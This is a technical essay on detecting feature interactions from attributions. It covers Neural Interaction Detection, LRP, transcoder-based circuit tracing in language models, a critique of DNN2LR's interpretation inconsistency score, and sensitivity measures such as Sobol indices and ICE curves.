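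On data from ten synthetic functions with known interactions, Neural Interaction Detection averaged an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a method based on regression trees, and between 0.70 and 0.76 for three other methods. AUC here is the probability that the score ranks an interacting pair above a pair that doesn't interact. The result for a given function could depend heavily on the network's architecture. On one function, giving each feature an extra network of its own raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996, because the plain network had represented some main effects as spurious interactions. On another, the same addition lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70, because the extra networks approximated the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) with three separate parabolas, and the interaction largely disappeared from the weights.

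For the two small networks, the score for x₁ and x₂ is 3 for f and 2 for g, although g contains no interaction. Taking absolute values discards the signs that make the units of g cancel. Tsang and colleagues give a version of g as a counterexample, but consider exact cancellation highly unlikely in practice because random fluctuations keep the weights from matching. That is reasonable, but partial cancellation doesn't require matching weights, and it would leave an interaction weaker than the score suggests.

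### The same function in different layers

Weights contain information about the hidden layers that gradients lack. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which proposed integrated gradients, requires an attribution method to give the same attributions to any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. This property is called implementation invariance. Gradients have it because the derivative of a function doesn't depend on how the function is computed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a sample, also have this property.

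For across-sample disagreement, this means that gradients can't show in which layer an interaction occurs. The network f can be rebuilt with two hidden layers:

u = relu(x₁) − relu(−x₁) + relu(x₂) − relu(−x₂)

f = relu(u) − 2 relu(u − 1)

The first hidden layer now has four units, each of which receives only one feature. By the same identity that makes g additive, u equals x₁ + x₂. The features are first combined in the second hidden layer, rather than in the first as in the original version. The two versions still have the same outputs everywhere and the same gradients everywhere except at the kinks, so an analyst couldn't tell them apart even with gradients from a million samples. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values wouldn't help either, since they depend only on outputs and gradients.

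Neural Interaction Detection does distinguish the two versions, but not usefully. Its score for x₁ and x₂ is 3 in the original and 0 in the deeper version, because no unit in the deeper version's first layer has nonzero weights on both features. Janizek and colleagues criticise the method because a score that changes while the function stays the same may describe unimportant details of the network's structure. Tsang and colleagues limited the score to the first hidden layer to keep the search fast, and their tests suggest that this is often enough for networks trained in the usual way.

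When the logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, that sum can't create an interaction, so any interaction must arise in the hidden layers. *DNN2LR*'s phrase "in the hidden layers" is therefore accurate but adds little. The disagreement doesn't show which hidden layer the interaction arose in.

Software can break the invariance at kinks. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) describes two PyTorch programs that compute the maximum of four numbers using different arrangements of ReLUs. The difference between their outputs is always zero, but PyTorch returns a nonzero derivative of that difference at some inputs.

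### Relevance propagation and the order of multiplication

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attribution method that depends on how the network carries out its computation. It works backwards from the output score, dividing each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* explains why this can violate implementation invariance. The chain rule makes derivatives independent of the intermediate steps, but LRP replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule doesn't generally hold.

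The violation doesn't affect every network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the ε-rule, a standard version of LRP, is equivalent to gradient times input when ReLU is the only nonlinearity. Comparing LRP scores across samples in such a network is the same as comparing gradient times input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same equivalence for the linear layers of transformers and recommends the gradient version because it avoids dividing by sums that may be close to zero.

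Transformers also contain attention, which moves information between the words of a text. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for products. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, gives each factor half of the product's score. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores then depend on the order of multiplication. Its example is x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24.

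If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the product x₁x₂ gets 12 and x₃ gets 12. Splitting the product's 12 equally between x₁ and x₂ gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Occlusion with a baseline of zero gives each feature 24 in both networks, because setting any feature to zero removes the whole output.

The order of multiplication also affects disagreement across samples. If x₃ rises from 4 to 8, the output doubles, and so does every LRP score. The score for x₁ increases by 6 in the network that multiplies x₁x₂ first, but by 12 in the other. Reordering the multiplications in the code could therefore change how features rank by disagreement.

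For an additive function, LRP scores can even disagree when there is no interaction to find. Suppose a network computes

y = x₁ + (x₁x₂)x₃ − x₁(x₂x₃)

The last two terms cancel, so y is just x₁, and its gradient for x₁ is always 1. But LRP gives x₁ a score of 2 + 6 − 12 = −4 at (2, 3, 4) and 2 at (2, 0, 4). These scores reflect the hidden layers, which compute two products that later cancel, but we can't infer from their disagreement that the network's output contains an interaction.

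You et al. also tested the effect on small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. Two networks had the same weights and differed only in the order in which they multiplied three matrices. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their occlusion scores and their integrated gradients scores each had a correlation of 1. Although the order didn't affect occlusion or integrated gradients, these two methods still disagreed with each other, with a correlation of −0.37. The networks also lacked the softmax, a function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Ordinary transformers apply it between the multiplications, so the multiplications can't simply be reordered, and the size of the effect in a full language model is unknown.

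The softmax also causes problems. You et al. found that AttnLRP scores for BERT, a language model, correlated at 0.22 with occlusion scores on film-review sentences from SST. An older version that treats the attention weights as constants correlated at 0.52. On longer reviews from IMDB, the two versions were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

### Links between hidden features in language models

Researchers who study language models often want attributions for steps inside the network as well as for its inputs. They use "feature" to mean a pattern in the network's internal activations, such as one that appears when the text contains a Polish surname. These patterns are called hidden features here to distinguish them from input features. An attribution between two hidden features measures how much the earlier one contributed to the later one on a particular prompt. It can differ between prompts,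 just as an input's attribution differs between applicants.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why. Let z be the activation of the earlier hidden feature and z′ that of the later one. The gradient-times-input attribution is

z × ∂z′/∂z

An MLP, a block of ordinary hidden units, usually sits between an earlier feature and a later one. Its nonlinearity makes the derivative of the later feature with respect to the earlier one depend on everything else in the prompt, as the gates do in a ReLU network. An analyst might find that a Polish-surname feature strongly activates a later feature on one prompt, but still not know whether an English-surname feature would do the same, or whether the Polish-surname feature ever fails to do so.

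Their solution is to replace the MLP by a transcoder. This is a wider ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce the MLP's output while keeping most of its units off. Each unit of the transcoder is a hidden feature, with an encoder vector that determines when it activates and a decoder vector that it adds to the output. The contribution of feature i to a later feature k, at the same word or word fragment (token), is

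zᵢ × (dᵢ · eₖ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i and eₖ is the encoder vector of feature k. Only the activation zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the weights and stays fixed after training. If it is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 in every prompt, so direct contributions agree whenever the source activation is the same.

The fixed part can be informative without any prompts. For one transcoder feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds mainly to Polish surnames.

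Interactions haven't vanished from such a model. They arise when a ReLU turns the sum of the contributions into an activation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work through a consequence that amounts to a four-point contrast. Before the nonlinearity, a hidden feature's input is additive, so for two numbers in an addition problem its values obey

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

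A hidden feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Suppose each number contributes separately to the feature's input, and the feature is active when that input is positive. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, so no hidden feature can detect a sum in one step from the separate numbers. Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 found intermediate features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This analysis does locate an interaction within the layers, because it examines the hidden features directly.

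### Links that vary with the prompt

Transcoders remove the variation that comes from the MLP, but not from attention. In the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, a contribution from one token to another is multiplied by the attention score between them, which depends on the prompt. The links can therefore differ between two prompts even when the source activation is the same.

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by holding attention fixed at the values it took on the prompt. The nodes of a graph include active hidden features, input tokens and possible outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

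A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the weight of all the linear paths between them. With attention and the denominators used for normalisation held constant, a target's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses a similar linear graph for single inputs, and notes that one forward and one backward pass are enough to analyse it.

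Part of w, which Ameisen and colleagues call the virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. It is the inner product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors in the layers between them. The part that runs through attention changes with the attention pattern. If the edge between two hidden features differs between prompts, the cause may be the source's activation, the attention pattern, or both. Unlike a single gradient, the graph can separate these causes.

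Holding attention constant also hides some interactions. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model is given the beginning of an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" and completes it with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no effect in the graph. They suspect that it matters mainly by influencing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits with a method designed to explain why each attention head attends where it does.

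One might hope to avoid prompts altogether and read the fixed virtual weights. The difficulty is interference: millions of hidden features share the same internal space, so two that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this by multiplying the virtual weight V by a statistic from real text:

V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

E stands for the average over the data. The factor is large if the source tends to be active when the target is. In their example, a feature for naming games, many more of the strongest links made sense after the correction. However, the correction also makes some links with tiny virtual weights strong merely because the two features often occur together, and it handles inhibition poorly.

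All these weights belong to a replacement model, which may work differently from the original. The largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token on only about half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they note that the mechanisms may still differ. They therefore changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They also compared two kinds of replacement on a prompt about Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version, on which they base their graphs, compressed the Copenhagen features into the first layer. If the features also reinforce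 each other across layers in the original model, the cross-layer graph places part of the computation in the wrong layer.

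## The interpretation inconsistency score and its tests

To infer interactions from disagreement, *DNN2LR* needs a number for how far an attribution departs from the usual one for its feature. The paper calls this number the interpretation inconsistency. It belongs to one feature in one sample, such as "teacher" for a particular applicant. Let ŷ be the network's prediction for that applicant and e the embedding of "teacher". The first step is to compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to the embedding:

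w = ∂ŷ / ∂e

The second step is to average this gradient over all samples that contain a teacher, which gives w̄. The third is to take the gap between the two and project it on the embedding, and the last is to square the result:

d = [(w − w̄) · e]²

All teachers have the same embedding, so the dot product is just this applicant's gradient times input, a, minus the average for teachers, ā:

d = (a − ā)²

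In the example behind Lemma 1, a teacher in the north had an attribution of 1 and a teacher in the south had 2. With one applicant in each region, the average is 1.5 and both applicants score 0.25.

The gap is deliberately absolute rather than relative because, according to the paper, a feature with little influence on the prediction is unlikely to produce a useful interaction. Suppose one feature's attributions in two samples are −0.01 and 0.01, and another's are 5 and 5.1. The first feature scores 0.0001 and the second 0.0025, even though the first reverses its effect and the second barely changes.

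### The score in the three-sample example

The earlier example used f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + x₃² and three samples that all have x₁ = 1. The gradients for x₁ are 2, 5 and 5, with a mean of 4. The gaps from the mean are −2, 1 and 1, and squaring them gives scores of 4, 1 and 1. Here are the scores for all three features, with each feature's number in place of its embedding.

| Sample | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
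| A = (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B = (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C = (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sample A has the highest score for x₁ because it is in the minority, even though x₂ is 0 there and the product term adds nothing to its output. If x₂ were 0 in only one sample out of a hundred, the mean gradient would be 4.97, and that sample would score about 8.8 while each of the others scored about 0.001. The function has the same product term for all hundred samples, so a high score means only that the sample is unusual, not that the interaction is stronger there.

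The zeros for x₂ have two causes. In B and C, x₂ has the same value and the same gradient, so the gap from the average is zero. In A, x₂ has a value that no other sample shares. A value seen only once always scores zero, regardless of how the network uses it, because the average is the sample's own gradient. This is also why x₃ scores zero in C.

An outlying attribution also scores lower when few samples share the feature value. With two samples, the mean lies halfway between their attributions, so each sample scores a quarter of the squared difference, which is 2.25 for attributions of 2 and 5. An attribution of 2 among hundreds of 5s would score almost 9.

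For a continuous field such as income, nearly every value would appear only once. The 2020 version of *DNN2LR* therefore divides each numerical field three times, into 10, 100 and 1,000 ranges. This technique, called multi-granularity discretisation, comes from *AutoCross* (2019), 4Paradigm's tool for finding cross features. The network receives the range instead of the exact income, so everyone in a range has the same embedding and can be compared fairly. Very fine ranges may still contain too few applicants to give a useful average.

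### Four logic gates

To check that the score responds to interactions, the 2020 preprint used four data sets, one each for the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR (which is 1 when the inputs are equal). Each data set has two binary fields, α and β, and four different samples. The researchers trained a network on each data set until its AUC reached 1.0, meaning that it ranked every positive sample above every negative one.

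They expected low scores for AND and OR, because logistic regression can represent both without a cross feature, and high scores for XOR and XNOR, because it can't represent either without one. Each network has eight scores, one for each field in each sample.

| Operation | Average of the eight scores | Lowest and highest | Four-point contrast of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.0002 | 0.0000 to 0.0006 | 1 |
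| OR | 0.0002 | 0.0000 to 0.0005 | −1 |
| XNOR | 0.0125 | 0.0000 to 0.0308 | 2 |
| XOR | 0.0174 | 0.0065 to 0.0411 | −2 |

The average scores differed as expected, by a factor of about 60 to 90. Individual scores are less reliable. For XNOR, the sample with α = 0 and β = 1 has scores of 0.0000 and 0.0003. For AND, which doesn't need a cross according to the preprint, the same sample has higher scores, 0.0006 and 0.0004, so someone who looked only at that sample would pick the wrong operation.

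Some of the published numbers also don't fit the definition. Each value of α occurs in two of the four samples. The average of two gradients lies halfway between them, so both samples should have the same score. But for XNOR with α = 0, the scores are 0.0105 and 0.0000. Perhaps the researchers averaged over all four samples instead of the two that share the value. That would change what the test measures, because curvature in α alone can make the gradients at α = 0 and α = 1 differ.

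The bigger question is what the test distinguishes, because AND and OR are both interactions on the scale of the labels, 0 and 1. The four-point contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. AND is also the product of its inputs. The preprint treats both as cases in which the fields don't need crossing, which is true for logistic regression.

The gates differ in whether an additive logit is enough. For AND it is. With the logit

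z = 10α + 10β − 15

the four logits are −15, −5, −5 and 5, and the only positive one belongs to the sample with both inputs on. XOR has no such solution. An additive logit obeys

z(0, 0) + z(1, 1) = z(0, 1) + z(1, 0)

and to rank the XOR samples correctly, both logits on the right would have to be larger than both on the left. The sums couldn't then be equal. The same argument with the sides exchanged rules out XNOR. A network that learns either operation must have an interaction in its logit, while a network that learns AND or OR needn't have one. The usual name for this distinction is linear separability, and it's what the four averages follow.

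The size of the difference supports this reading. If the outputs were exactly αβ for AND and α + β − 2αβ for XOR, the attributions for α = 1 would be 0 and 1 for AND, and 1 and −1 for XOR. The scores would then be 0.25 and 1, a ratio of 4, far below the observed 60 to 90.

On the probability scale, which the preprint uses to define its attributions, the score can be zero despite a strong interaction. The AND network with the additive logit above has output probabilities close to 0 or 1, with a contrast of 0.98. But at α = 1 the gradient for α is about 0.066 whether β is 0 or 1, because the sigmoid is equally steep at logits of −5 and 5. The score for α = 1 is therefore zero.

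This matters little if the aim is to improve a logistic regression, which doesn't benefit from a cross of AND's two inputs. It does matter for the broader claim that the score shows which features interact in the network, because the score mislabels two of the four gates unless "interact" means interact in the logit.

The gates also don't provide a threshold for judging other networks, because the score ranks features within one model and has no absolute meaning. Multiplying a function by 10 makes every gradient 10 times as large and every score 100 times as large, even though the features still interact in the same way. A probability can't be rescaled so freely, but its gradients still depend on how confident the network is, so a score of 0.01 might be high for one credit model and low for another.

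### From scores to cross features

Both preprints use the score to choose cross features, such as "female teacher", for a logistic regression. The choice is difficult because there are so many possible crosses. With 100 fields there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 groups of four, over four million in total. The score reduces these to a few hundred before any reach the logistic regression.

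The 2020 version of *DNN2LR* starts with an ordinary network that has a ten-number embedding for each category, two ReLU layers (400 and 100 units on most data sets), and a sigmoid output. It holds back a fifth of the training samples for validation and computes a table of inconsistency scores, with one row per validation sample and one column per field.

The next step keeps the largest scores in the whole table, typically the top 5%, and marks the corresponding features as having interacted in those samples. The cutoff is a share of the scores, which suits scores that have no absolute meaning. But the method then marks features in every network, so it can't show whether a network contains any interactions at all. If a network were nearly additive, the top 5% would be small errors, and the method would still build crosses from them.

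The method then counts, for every group of two, three or four fields, the samples in which all members are marked. If occupation and region are both marked in 800 validation samples, their pair gets a count of 800. The groups with the highest counts become the candidates, usually 3N of them, where N is the number of fields. With 100 fields, this keeps 300 of more than four million possible groups.

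The counts favour small groups because any sample with three marked fields also counts towards each pair among them. A triple can therefore never have a higher count than any of its pairs, and larger groups enter the list only after the pairs they contain, except when counts are tied.

The rest of the procedure doesn't use the network. The researchers train one logistic regression with the original fields and all the candidates. They select crosses one at a time, starting from the part of the logit that comes from the original fields. For each remaining candidate, they add its contribution to the logit, using the trained weights, and compute the AUC on the validation samples. They select the candidate with the highest AUC and repeat this until no remaining candidate raises the AUC. They don't retrain the regression between steps, so each step needs little more than an addition and a new ranking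 of the predictions for each candidate.

### How high scores suggest false pairs

A mark says that a feature's attribution is unusual in a sample. It doesn't identify the partner. The counting step fills this gap by assuming that fields with high scores in the same samples interact with each other. A function with two separate interactions shows how that can fail:

f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Let each feature be −1 or 1, and suppose that each is 1 in 90% of the samples, independently of the rest. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.8. The score of x₁ is therefore

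d₁ = [x₁(x₂ − 0.8)]² = (x₂ − 0.8)²

because x₁² is always 1. This equals 0.04 when x₂ is 1 and 3.24 when x₂ is −1. So the score of x₁ is high exactly when its partner has the rare value, and its own value is irrelevant. In the same way, x₂ scores high when x₁ is −1, x₃ when x₄ is −1, and x₄ when x₃ is −1.

Each feature has a high score in 10% of the samples, so keeping the top 10%, the largest share tested in the 2020 preprint, marks exactly these cases. The true pair x₁ and x₂ is marked together when both features are −1, and the false pair x₁ and x₃ when x₂ and x₄ are both −1. Each happens in 1% of the samples. All six pairs have the same expected count. The scores correctly show that every feature interacts with something, but the counts contain no information about which features interact with each other.

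Dependence between fields can make the result worse than a tie. Suppose x₂ and x₄ always have the same value and everything else stays as before. Then x₁ and x₃ both score high whenever that shared value is −1, which happens in 10% of the samples. Each true pair, such as x₁ and x₂, still scores high together in only 1%, so the false pair x₁ and x₃ tops the list. Credit data could easily produce this pattern because many fields record related facts about the same applicant.

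This does no harm with only four features, because all 11 possible groups fit within the limit of 3N = 12 candidates, so the true pairs are included whatever their rank. With 100 features arranged in 50 separate products of this kind, there would be only 300 places for 4,950 pairs with about the same count. If those places were filled at random, only about three of the 50 true pairs would become candidates.

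Other functions suit the counting step much better, including some that ReLU networks represent easily. Take

f = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) + relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1.5)

with features that are 0 or 1, and suppose that each is 1 in 10% of the samples. The first unit is on only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and in those samples the gradients for both features rise from 0 to 1 together. Each then scores 0.81, compared with 0.01 or less in all other samples. In 10,000 samples, x₁ and x₂ should be marked together about 100 times. For x₁ and x₃ this requires all four features to be 1, which should happen about once. The counts now separate the true pairs from the false ones by a factor of 100.

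In this second function, one gate changes the gradients for both of its inputs in the same sample, whereas in the first, each feature's gradient depends only on its partner's value. It is hard to say how closely the networks in the experiments resemble either function, and the resemblance probably differs between data sets.

Raw counts can also produce false pairs when one field has high scores almost everywhere. If income is marked in 40% of the samples, and region and age in 5% each, then income and region would be marked together by chance in 2% of the samples, but region and age in only 0.25%. Pairs with income would fill the top of the list even if region and age were the pair that interacts. The 2020 preprint similarly criticizes conditional mutual information, an older way to choose crosses, because when one field is very informative by itself, any cross that contains it looks informative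 too.

### Accuracy and speed

The main experiments measure how well the final logistic regression predicts. The 2020 version of *DNN2LR* reports AUC, in per cent, for seven data sets, five of them public. Employee contains requests for access to resources at Amazon, Adult contains census data, and Criteo records clicks on advertisements. MovieLens is used to predict whether a user will like a film, with more than 100 features that the researchers designed by hand. Allstate contains insurance claims, divided into small and large ones. The other two, RW1 and RW2, come from real applications.

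| Data set | Logistic regression | Network | AutoCross | DNN2LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 86.75 | 87.85 | 89.42 | 89.66 |
| Adult | 92.10 | 92.68 | 92.80 | 92.96 |
| Criteo | 78.51 | 79.95 | 80.31 | 80.48 |
| MovieLens | 81.36 | 85.86 | 84.33 | 86.25 |
| Allstate | 86.10 | 86.60 | 86.41 | 86.72 |
| RW1 | 72.36 | 74.60 | 72.67 | 76.23 |
| RW2 | 78.16 | 79.68 | 78.29 | 79.91 |

DNN2LR had the highest AUC on every data set and was the only crossing method to beat the plain network on all seven. Its lead over the network ranged from 0.12 points on Allstate to 1.81 on Employee. The researchers ran the method ten times with different starting weights and found that its improvement over the best competitor was statistically significant on each data set. The repeated runs make it less likely that the results came from a lucky training run, which is a concern because the method depends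 on one particular network's gradients.

DNN2LR and AutoCross differ by less than a quarter of a point on the Employee, Adult and Criteo datasets. On the other four, which have more fields, DNN2LR leads by 0.31 to 3.56 points.

*AutoCross* uses beam search, which extends only the most promising crosses at each stage. It starts from all pairs, and to save time it tests candidates on small batches of the data. According to the 2020 preprint, the number of batches must be at least

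1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ = 2ᵐ − 1

where m is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, rounded up. For the 4,950 pairs from 100 fields, m is 13 and the data must be divided into at least 8,191 batches. A million samples would leave only about 120 in each. The preprint argues that such small batches make AutoCross unreliable on wide data, and the results fit this explanation. They suggest that a short list of candidates is valuable when there are many fields, because the regression can then use all the data to judge each one.

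Adding the crosses to the plain logistic regression raised its AUC by between 0.62 points on Allstate and 4.89 points on MovieLens. On these data sets, the regression with crosses could replace the network without losing accuracy, and its users could still read a weight for every feature and cross.

The 2020 preprint also reports that, on data with many fields, DNN2LR ran 6 to 50 times faster than AutoCross and AutoFM, a factorization model. DNN2LR trains one network and one logistic regression, whereas AutoCross fits a small model for each candidate it examines.

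### How much of the gain comes from the score

These results don't require disagreement to indicate an interaction in every case. If a false pair enters the candidate list, the logistic regression gives it some weights, and the selection step can then leave it out. For the function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ with independent features, a cross of x₁ and x₃ wouldn't improve the regression, because the function averaged over x₂ and x₄ is 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₃, which the regression can represent without any cross. Since the method checks candidate pairs against the data, it can tolerate many false ones. This answers much of the objection to the counting step, at least for anyone who only wants better predictions.

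If a true pair never becomes a candidate, later steps can't recover it, and the regression can't show that it is missing. The selection step also accepts any candidate that raises the validation AUC, however slightly, and among 300 candidates, some will probably do so by chance. The separate test samples keep these chance gains from inflating the reported AUC, but the pairs stay in the model, where a lender might take them for real interactions.

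A good final AUC also doesn't show how much the interpretation inconsistency contributed. The procedure consists of the score, the counting, a logistic regression with 3N crosses, and the selection. The last two would improve on a plain regression with almost any sensible list of candidates. The obvious control would be to draw 3N crosses at random and put them through the same regression and selection.

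The number of fields affects how hard this control is to beat. With 10 fields there are 45 pairs and 30 candidates, so a random list made up only of pairs would already contain two thirds of them. A good result with so few fields is weak evidence that the score is informative. With 100 fields, 300 random pairs are only 6% of all pairs. If 20 pairs were useful, the random list would contain about one of them, and a method that did much better would show that its ranking is informative. If hundreds of pairs were useful, random candidates might do quite well.

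The length of the list provides some indirect evidence. The 2020 preprint varied it from N to 5N candidates and found that performance rose only slightly beyond 2N, except on Employee. This would make sense if the counts ranked the most useful crosses near the top. But when there are many fields, even 5N is a tiny fraction of the possible crosses, so a flat curve can't show whether better ones were left out. On Employee, accuracy rose more noticeably at 5N, which suggests that useful crosses had ranked lower there.

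The existing baselines don't isolate the effect of the inconsistency score. Conditional mutual information with logistic regression is the closest to DNN2LR, since it also selects crosses for the same kind of final model. It did worse than DNN2LR on every data set, by 0.37 points on Allstate and 4.09 on MovieLens. But it considers only pairs and ranks them by a statistic of the data, so the comparison changes several parts of the procedure at once. Factorization models, crossing layers built into networks and boosted decision trees differ from DNN2LR even more.

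A second useful control would take the candidates from another interaction detector, such as Neural Interaction Detection (2017), applied to the same network. If those candidates led to an equally good regression, the gain would come from using a network to propose crosses, and disagreement between attributions would be just one way to do it. The 2020 preprint's competing methods include neither this control nor random candidates.

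## Other measures of how a feature's effect varies across samples

Statisticians and engineers were measuring how a feature's effect varies long before *DNN2LR*. Many of them worked with slow computer simulations and wanted to know which of the many inputs mattered and which ones acted in combination. Their measures often mix interactions with own curvature, as a small example shows:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₃²

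Suppose the features are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which has a variance of 1/12. The gradient for x₃ is 2x₃, which has a variance of 1/3. Ranking features by the variance of their gradients would put x₃ first, with four times the gradient variance of x₁, although x₃ is the only feature that doesn't interact with another.

The variance of a gradient always splits into two parts:

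Var(∂ᵢf) = E[Var(∂ᵢf | xᵢ)] + Var(E[∂ᵢf | xᵢ])

The term E[Var(∂ᵢf | xᵢ)] is the variance of the gradient among samples that share a value of xᵢ, averaged over those values. It is zero if the feature has no interactions. The term Var(E[∂ᵢf | xᵢ]) measures how the average gradient changes with xᵢ, and for independent features it comes from the curvature of the feature's main effect. The first term is 0.083 for x₁ and 0 for x₃, and the second is 0 for x₁ and 0.333 for x₃. So a measure can isolate interactions by comparing samples that have the same value of the feature.

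### Elementary effects

Max Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed a method that doesn't make this comparison. The elementary effect of a feature is the change in output when the feature increases by a fixed step Δ, divided by the step:

EEᵢ(x) = [f(x with xᵢ + Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

An elementary effect is the change in a model's output when one feature moves by a finite step, divided by the size of the step. Morris's design changes one feature at a time along random paths, so computing r elementary effects for each of d features takes only r(d + 1) runs of the model. The analyst then computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature's effects. A large mean indicates a strong overall influence, and a large standard deviation indicates that the influence depends on where in the input space the step starts.

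The starting points differ in the feature's own value as well as in the other features, so a large standard deviation can come from curvature or from an interaction. Morris presented it as a sign of either. In a common version of the design, features take the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the step is 2/3. In the example, the elementary effect of x₁ equals x₂, so it takes the same four values, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The starting value of x₃ can only be 0 or 1/3, which gives effects of 2/3 and 4/3 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The two standard deviations are too similar to tell which feature interacts.

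### Squared gradients and shares of variance

Sobol indices do separate the two causes. They divide the variance of the output among the features. The first-order index of a feature is the share that it explains alone, and the total index adds every interaction that includes it:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

Sᵢᵗᵒᵗ = E[Var(f | all features except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

For independent features, the difference between a feature's total and first-order indices is the share of the output's variance due to its interactions. In the example, x₁ has a first-order index of 0.152 and a total index of 0.202, so its interaction with x₂ accounts for about 5% of the variance. The curvature of x₃ contributes equally to both of its indices, which are each 0.646.

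These indices take many runs to estimate. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes a cheaper substitute, the derivative-based global sensitivity measure, which in its basic form is the mean squared gradient:

νᵢ = E[(∂ᵢf)²]

Sobol and Kucherenko linked this measure to Sobol indices in 2009, and *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) is a recent addition to the same line of work. The link is an upper bound:

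Sᵢᵗᵒᵗ ≤ C × νᵢ / Var(f)

The constant C depends on the distribution of xᵢ and is 1/π² for a uniform feature on [0, 1]. The proof holds the other features fixed and subtracts from f its average over xᵢ. The result is a function of xᵢ that averages zero and has the same derivative as f. A Poincaré inequality bounds the mean square of this function by C times the mean square of its derivative. Averaging over the other features then gives the bound. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a more general version with weights.

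A small νᵢ therefore proves that a feature contributes little to the output's variance, even through interactions. This makes νᵢ useful for discarding features when Sobol indices would take too much computation, which is why *Sensitivity Analysis of the Information Gain in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (2023) uses it.

A large νᵢ is much less informative, because the mean squared gradient equals the square of the mean gradient plus the gradient's variance, so a steep straight line alone can make it large. In the example, νᵢ is 1/3 for x₁ and 4/3 for x₃, and the bounds on their total indices are 0.25 and 0.98. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* also gives a case with two normally distributed inputs where the bound is exact and equals 1/2 for each. The sum of two standard normal inputs produces the same numbers, though it has no interaction or curvature.

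Mixed partial derivatives, also called cross-derivatives, can isolate interactions because a feature's own curvature can't affect them. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) describes bounds that use these derivatives to limit the share of variance due to interactions.

### One curve per sample

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) uses a more visual method, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Each curve plots the model's output for one sample as the chosen feature varies over its range and the sample's other features stay fixed. With 500 loan applicants, a plot for income would have 500 curves. Averaging them gives the partial dependence plot, an older tool that shows only the average effect.

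If f splits into g(xᵢ) + h(r), any two curves differ by a constant, the difference between their values of h, so they are parallel even if they aren't straight. In the example, the curves for x₃ are copies of one parabola at different heights. The curves for x₁ are straight lines, and each line's slope is that sample's value of x₂, which is between 0 and 1.

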